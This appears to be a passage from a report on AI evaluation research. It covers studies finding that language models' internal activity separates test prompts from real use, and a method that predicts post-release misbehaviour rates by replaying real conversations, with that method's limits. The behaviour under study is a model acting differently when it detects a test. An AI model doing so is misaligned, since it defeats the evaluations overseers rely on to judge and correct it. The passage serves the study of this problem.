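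Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. Such a classifier might detect only differences in format. The distinction may often have little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on what models did.

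One remedy is to make the test distribution resemble real use more closely. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies contained each kind of misbehaviour. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

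The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, and one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. The method also can't measure very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million of them has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Conversations with an earlier model may contain no examples of what users will ask once a new model can do more.
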